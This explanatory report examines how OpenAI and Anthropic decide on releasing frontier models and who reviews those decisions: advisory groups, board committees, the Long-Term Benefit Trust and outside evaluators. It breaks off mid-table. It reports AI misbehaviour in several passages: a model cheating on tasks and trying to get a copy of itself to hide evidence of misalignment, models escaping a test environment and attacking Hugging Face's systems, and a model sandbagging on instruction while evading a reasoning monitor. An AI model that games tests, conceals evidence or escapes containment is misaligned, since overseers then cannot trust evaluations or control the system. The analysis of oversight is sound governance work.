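# Internal advisory groups and external reviewers in frontier AI developers' safety decisions

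## What is decided, who reviews it and what independence means

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and whether the models could act against the wishes of the people running them. The company that built a model usually then decides whether it is safe enough to use or release, though laws in some places now affect how it makes that decision.

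Groups of senior staff, board committees, outside nonprofits and other bodies check the company's judgment. Some can delay a release, while others can only advise or learn of a decision after the company has made it.

### Decisions and safety frameworks

A developer of a powerful model has to decide whether to train it further, whether to let its own staff and software use it inside the company, and whether to release it to customers. At each of these points, it also has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The safeguards are filters on the model's answers, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security against theft.

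Internal use of a model is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) treat it as a separate deployment decision, since a company might use a strong model to automate its research, and add that the same reasoning could extend to decisions about further training. Anthropic gives a more specific reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): in the near term, the risk of sabotage by an AI system applies mostly inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

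A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what safeguards it requires. It typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and attaches safeguards to each threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whatever its plans for release. Tests alone do not establish whether safeguards are sufficient, so a person or a committee has to decide.

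Anthropic has moved further towards written argument. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The version in force since February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced the Risk Report, a periodic document on the risks of Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for continuing.

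### Inability arguments and what replaces them

The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it cannot cause a given harm. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and describe how to make one. A red team, people who play the attacker, works out how users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out those plans. The developer trains the model further on these tasks and checks that it still fails.

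The conclusion holds only if the extra training draws out what the model can do, later changes to the model do not give it the ability it lacked, and the red team thinks up attacks about as well as real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues consider the third assumption hard to justify, because users may connect the model to software that the red team never tried.

An outsider with good access to the model can repeat much of this work without taking the developer's word for the result, but the company's help still matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270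 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The arguments that replace inability depend much more on the company. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn first to control (safeguards stop a capable model from doing harm), then to trustworthiness (the model could do harm but reliably does not) and eventually to deference (trusted AI advisers vouch for other systems). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicted that early cases would rest on inability, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed other arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) is more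 pessimistic about control, because a control argument assumes that the red team's attacks are at least as good as the model's own. That assumption becomes difficult to defend once the model is comparable to human experts.

By 2026 inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, were becoming harder to make. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

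*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model and was pausing work as a result. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released Astra two days later, citing significantly strengthened protections in its *Safety overview* (2026). It had also said it would restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The case for release had to rest on these protections, since nobody could any longer argue that Astra was too weak to do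 damage.

The company holds most of the evidence for such a case. Anthropic expects a developer's argument against sabotage to begin with the limits of what its models can do, and later to draw on internal access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. To check any of this, a reviewer needs logs, incident records and people to question.

OpenAI told METR of internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. But it warned that a later model with fewer recorded incidents might only have learned to evade the monitoring, and that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether such a model is better behaved or better at avoiding detection.

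### Four kinds of reviewer

An internal adviser is an employee or group of employees that examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff leaders, can recommend anything from approving a deployment to requiring stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, and may reject the advice.

Board oversight means that directors supervise managers' decisions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board has the authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*.

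In an external evaluation, people outside the developer test a model, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees such work as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise.

External review is an outsider's published judgment of the developer's own risk assessment or decision. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers who read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on its reasoning. An audit is stricter. An outsider checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence the outsider can verify. Anthropic has promised to commission something close to an audit about once a year, in which a third party checks whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The check deliberately excludes whether the resulting decisions were good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,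 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify companies' safety claims and evaluate their practices. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess models, so they have a stake in the idea, though they also propose a body to oversee the auditors.

Testing a model is a different job from reviewing the decision about it. An outside laboratory might correctly report that a model can break into corporate networks, and the developer might accept the finding and still release the model. Whether that is reckless depends on how well the filters work, who gets access, how fast staff respond to abuse and what good the model is likely to do. Benchmarks don't measure whether the benefits justify the risks, which Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports.

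The organisations involved make the same distinction. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to its own evaluations under its framework. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on the website of the nonprofit METR, lists METR's model evaluations separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments. METR also told readers not to take its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

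### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The first voluntary commitments were mostly about testing. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, including by independent experts, for all major public releases of models more powerful than those then available. They also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations. The commitments gave outsiders no role in deciding whether to release a model, and the promised expert testing applied only to public releases, not to models that companies kept for their own use.

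The UK government announced in May 2024 that 16 companies had signed a broader set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliged signatories to publish a safety framework and to hold back a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. It was less strict about outsiders. Companies would consider the results of independent evaluations "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" external actors helped to assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. On a literal reading, a company could keep that last promise by explaining that no outsider was involved. Even so, the Seoul text treated checking a company's conduct as separate from testing its models, which the White House pledges had not done.

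### Six questions about any reviewer

"Independent" covers a wide range of arrangements. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 by who controls the auditor. Their scale was designed for audits of AI agents, but it also applies well to reviews of developers' safety decisions. At grade 0, a team checks its own work. At grade 1, colleagues who answer to the same managers check it, and at grade 2, the audited company pays an outside firm to do so. At grade 3, someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the reviewer, who has an enforceable right of access.

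They grade the evidence separately, by who could have altered it undetected. Logs under the developer's control score only 1, however many the reviewer reads. A third scale covers technology that the reviewer shares with the system under review, which matters when reviewers use AI models. If the misses of *n* AI reviewers have correlation ρ, the reviewers are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent reviewers.

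For people reviewing a company's decisions, six practical questions cover most of the ground.

1. **Who appoints and removes the reviewer?** A reviewer whom the chief executive can replace has a reason to be agreeable.
2. **Who pays?** METR lives mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free model access from them.
3. **What does the reviewer see, and when?** Full access a month after release cannot change the release. Completeness matters as well: an authentic log of half the traffic proves nothing about the other half.
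4. **Who sets the question?** Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, because a developer that chooses the question can choose one it expects to pass.
5. **Who controls publication?** OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report before it appeared and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it considers checks for confidential material reasonable.
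6. **What follows from disagreement?** The company may have to wait, or give a public answer, or it may be free to carry on.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Corvid plans to release a model that has crossed the company's threshold for cyberattacks, and it brings in a nonprofit called Lantern as a reviewer. A foundation covers Lantern's costs. Four weeks before the release date, Lantern gets the full risk assessment, the monitoring logs and interviews with staff. It is free to choose its own question, and asks whether Corvid's monitoring would detect an attack split across many accounts. Lantern therefore passes the tests of independence on payment, access and choice of question.

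It fails on the other three. Corvid's chief executive chose Lantern and can end the contract with a week's notice. Lantern needs Corvid's consent to publish anything that draws on confidential material. If Lantern objects, Corvid does not have to delay the release or even reply.

Lantern finds that Corvid tested its monitoring only against attackers with a single account. Corvid's security team thinks the gap is minor, so Corvid goes ahead with the release on schedule. It does not consent to publication of the detailed findings. Corvid truthfully announces that an outside organisation had extensive access before launch, but customers cannot tell from the announcement whether Lantern approved.

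If Lantern had been free to publish, it could have told customers about the gap, but Corvid would still have released the model on the same day. If Lantern's objection had instead forced a vote of Corvid's board, the board might have delayed the release, though the public might never have learned why.

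## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board safety committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the company's leadership, and its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) check the company's decisions about dangerous models. Most of their rules are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The rest come from terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware later that year.

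### From test results to a recommendation

The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as software agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. It also covers major changes to existing products, such as letting customers train a model further. The SAG decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts.

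The SAG considers the scores, but they do not determine its judgment. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat the indicative threshold on three of four tests of practical biology and missed it on the fourth, which covers repairing faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative, but it still treated the model as High as a precaution, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

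For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then matches each way to safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk.

The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The listed options do not include recommending that OpenAI cancel a release, although the SAG could presumably set conditions that the company cannot meet.

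The group also considers what rivals have done. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must still be stronger than the rival's.

The SAG depends on other employees for all this evidence. A Preparedness team originally did this work, but in April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that OpenAI had spread it across several teams and put all governance under the SAG. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

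### What leadership and the board can do

The SAG's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. It can reject the SAG's advice or decide without the group's participation, since the SAG has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms, which it can renew. It appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

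If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report, and the chair works out an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no deadline for this.

OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so they could find out if leadership had overruled the group. Outsiders have no right to request this summary. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not expressly promise to disclose a rejected recommendation.

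The board oversees OpenAI's leadership. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand information. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require leadership to wait for the committee before a release, but in practice the committee does see models beforehand. OpenAI said in September 2024 that leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has since testified about a "final review".

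### Outside tests and expert opinion

Outsiders can test a model's capabilities or safeguards, or advise the SAG, only if OpenAI wants them to. OpenAI will arrange outside capability tests if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and such tests are "available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to safeguard tests. The SAG "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence before it, for instance from a specialist in biological risk who knows little about AI. The group reads this opinion alongside other material. The framework gives the expert no right to see the SAG's recommendation or to publish a view of it.

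OpenAI has since added a standing panel, the Frontier Risk Council. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported the company's plan to have experienced cyber defenders on the council work closely with OpenAI's teams. The council's work later extended beyond computer security to commenting on OpenAI's scenarios for the most serious biological threats.

### How the structure developed

Before the SAG existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the joint board's approval. Kevin Roose reported the allegation in the New York Times in June 2024, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*.

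Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that a small trial had included an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed it beforehand. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the company's independent directors learned of the missing approval from an employee after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Requiring the joint board's approval offered little protection if a company could start a test without asking for it and the directors found out by chance.

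OpenAI published a beta version of the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework created the Preparedness team and the SAG and limited the development and deployment of models based on their risk level. The 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels and introduced the two reports that the SAG now reviews.

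The board's committee came later, in May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of four directors. One of them was Altman, who as chief executive was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security, also joined. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety processes within 90 days, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

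In September 2024, Altman left the committee, and Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed the conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two nonprofits that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, has tracked them. Several concern safety decisions:

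- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The chair of the SSC sits only on the foundation's board, but can observe meetings of the company's board.
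- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must serve only on that board.
- The company must provide the foundation with staff and resources free of charge.

These terms give the SSC more power than the framework does, because they let the committee itself require changes, while the framework leaves it to the full board to reverse a decision. The extent of the committee's right of approval is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security".

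OpenAI has not written the new terms into the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws, but it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who sits on the two bodies

The Preparedness Framework does not name the SAG's members. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years and in the role for two months. The spokesperson did not name the other members. Agarwal's one-year term would have come up for renewal in early 2026, and no later list of members appears to be public.

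More is known about the SSC, which Kolter still chairs. In September 2024 the other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. After the restructuring, Fortune (2025) noted that all three also sat on OpenAI's board.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a director of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, but the Foundation, which appointed him, says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore appears to be the second foundation-only director that the attorneys general required. If D'Angelo,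 Nakasone and Seligman have all stayed, the SSC now has five members.

Christiano has also kept his post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, went through these steps in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the first warning was based on expert assessments and only a few days of tests.

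The later evidence was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, basic tools and the source code of a widely used browser, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours the model had broken into a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI adopted the more cautious interpretation but has not explained how the SAG weighed Irregular's finding against that of OpenAI's experts.

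OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI seems to have planned for a different order of events in its framework. It had committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

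In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising Astra's protections instead of drawing on standards written in advance.

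OpenAI has partly conceded this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, said the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI resumed the large training run ten days after that post and released Astra the following week. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The SAG therefore had to judge whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk without a published Critical standard to compare them with.

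OpenAI writes in the system card for the release that the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the SAG recommended the release and leadership agreed, but readers cannot learn the wording of the recommendation, whether any member dissented or what conditions the group proposed. The system card also does not mention any review by the SSC. OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report because details in the full version could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but it does not explain why the SAG's conclusion has to stay private.

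The missing reasoning matters more because OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed on tests. It had instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, and OpenAI considers it better aligned than its predecessor. But the finding that Astra falls below the High level for AI self-improvement relied heavily on capability tests, and outsiders cannot tell how much the SAG discounted them.

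### Six questions for the SAG and the SSC

The two bodies differ most in who appoints them and in what happens when they object.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the reviewer? | The chief executive or a designate appoints members for one-year terms | It is a committee of the foundation's board, and its chair may not sit on the company's board |
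| Who pays? | OpenAI employs the members | Members are part-time directors, and the company must fund the foundation's support staff |
| What does the reviewer see, and when? | Both internal reports before deployment, and further tests on request | Briefings from leadership before major releases, and other information on demand |
| Who sets the question? | The framework sets it, but the SAG approves the threat models and decides doubtful cases of coverage | The agreements cover "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined |
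| Who controls publication? | OpenAI, which may summarise or redact | The committee issues no regular public account of its decisions |
| What follows from disagreement? | Leadership can overrule the group or proceed without it | The committee can require changes or halt a release |

The SAG would score 1 on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for auditors, because its members answer to the same managers as the people whose work they check. The SSC is harder to place because it has an enforceable power that few outside reviewers have, but it works from evidence that the company prepares.

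### Why use insiders at all?

Insiders can see material that a company would hesitate to share with outsiders. The SAG reads the full Safeguards Report, including details that OpenAI withholds from the public, and its members can question the engineers who built the safeguards. Insiders can also act early. For example, after a few days of test results, OpenAI imposed new restrictions on Astra overnight, weeks before the model was ready for customers.

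Outside testers often start later and have less time than a permanent internal group, which can return to unfinished questions later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. It found that the model had abilities that could help it do so, but limited time restricted the depth of the analysis, and the institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

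These advantages are weaker for the SSC, whose members have other jobs and rely on leadership's briefings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although its committee can stop a release.

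The Hugging Face incident shows why staff and information matter. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI made these choices about how to test a model well before any decision to release one. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about them at the time. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

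Critics also object that most of the SSC's known members are directors of the company they oversee. A director who has just approved plans that depend on a new model may be reluctant to delay it. To address this, the agreements make the mission the only permissible consideration in safety decisions, and directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. However, outsiders have little means of checking what influenced a particular vote.

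The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. This is stronger evidence than the public record offers for the SAG, and it suggests that the SSC is more than a formality. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish which models were involved or why the SSC wanted them delayed, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever insisted on a delay that leadership strongly opposed.

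## Anthropic's executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under Anthropic's published safety policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has assessed its risks properly and whether its plans can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that elects most of the board, usually learn of the decision afterwards. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's policy gives no such routine power to anyone outside management.

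These rules come from version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. As in any company, the directors can still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so the Trust's influence on safety decisions depends largely on whom it puts on the board.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model on public release. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if the company judges that they pose significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The approval has four steps:

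1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report along with the comments. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
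4. They promptly send the board and the Trust the report, their decisions and the internal criticism.

The criticism goes with the report, so directors and trustees can find out whether staff objected. But the executives do not have to wait for a response before acting.

Besides signing reports, the RSO approves decisions about developing and deploying models, checks that major contracts fit the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives complaints that the company has broken its rules, and interprets unclear rules. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. The policy does not specify who can dismiss the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Since a report needs approval from both, the RSO could presumably block it by refusing to sign, but that would mean defying the chief executive.

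Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. The policy does not expressly require the four steps for these analyses. The next Risk Report must discuss whether past decisions to use such models internally still appear reasonable. The board and the Trust might therefore first read about a model in a full Risk Report months after Anthropic's staff began using it.

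### When the argument depends on rivals

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if what the company calls marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. This analysis judges Anthropic's systems against the risks that other developers create anyway. For example, if Anthropic found that a new model would seriously help people trying to build a biological weapon, but a rival already sold a similar model with weaker filters, Anthropic could argue that its own release would add little danger.

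The report then has to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

The Trust can block a Risk Report only in this case, but it may become common. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

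The policy does not specify who judges whether rivals' role is "major". The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, so the executives whom the exception constrains would probably decide, at least at first, whether it applies. They also have a reason to avoid it, because a report that finds the risk low in absolute terms needs only two signatures, while one that finds the risk high and cites rivals' role needs the agreement of two more bodies. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies. Employees who read the full report might notice if Anthropic broke that promise.

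### The Trust and the directors it elects

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, chairs the Trust. More recent members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has experience in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 and is now on OpenAI's safety committee.

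The Trust's main power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. The number it can elect grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that by October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those seats, and the fourth was vacant. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

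The fourth Trust seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The vacancy reduced the Trust's directors from a four-to-three majority to a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive could break unless he had a conflict of interest. From May until at least early October, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others even if all three agreed, though the trustees could have filled the seat at any time.

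Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops takes this to mean that the Trust could then try to prevent the transfer through its directors.

From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic's corporate charter contained no such provision in October 2026, and the Trust's shares could not become ordinary shares without the Trust's agreement. loops concluded that the provision must be in the agreement that governs the Trust, which Anthropic had not published.

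### What the flotation changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a new structure with five classes of shares, of which the public could buy only Class A.

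| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which owns the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
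| T | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |

The general matters include electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders win these votes even if every other shareholder opposes them, and they keep this power however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors.

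The Trust kept its power to choose most of the board. However, the filing gives it a majority of the *authorised* seats, so an empty seat could again leave it without a majority of the directors who vote.

The people who can override the Trust appear to have changed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Overruling it is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to eventually run Anthropic, once enough of the founders have left.

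This does much more to protect the Trust from outside investors, who might want faster releases and higher profits, than from the founders, who run the company the Trust is supposed to check. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, similarly argued that the founders' votes could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns but leave decisions about safety with a small group.

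### The powers added in April 2026

Until the spring of 2026 the Trust had little formal part in the safety policy itself. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, made three additions:

- **Requesting a review.** If the Trust asks for an external review of a Risk Report, or part of one, Anthropic must arrange it. The review can be public or private, and the policy does not settle who chooses.
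- **Approving reviewers.** Anthropic selects the external reviewers but needs the Trust's approval. It only has to consult the board.
- **Regular briefings.** Anthropic must keep the trustees informed about model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

Part-time trustees who lack the expertise to challenge a technical report can bring in a reviewer who has it, and can refuse one who seems too close to the company. But a request for review does not oblige the executives to wait for the result.

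Commentators reported that the Trust had not used its new powers by August 2026. It had few chances to do so, since Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months. Outsiders cannot easily tell how useful the briefings are, because Anthropic does not promise to publish what it tells the trustees or how they respond.

Taken together, the policy divides decisions as follows.

| Decision | Management | Board | Trust |
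|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO approve | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
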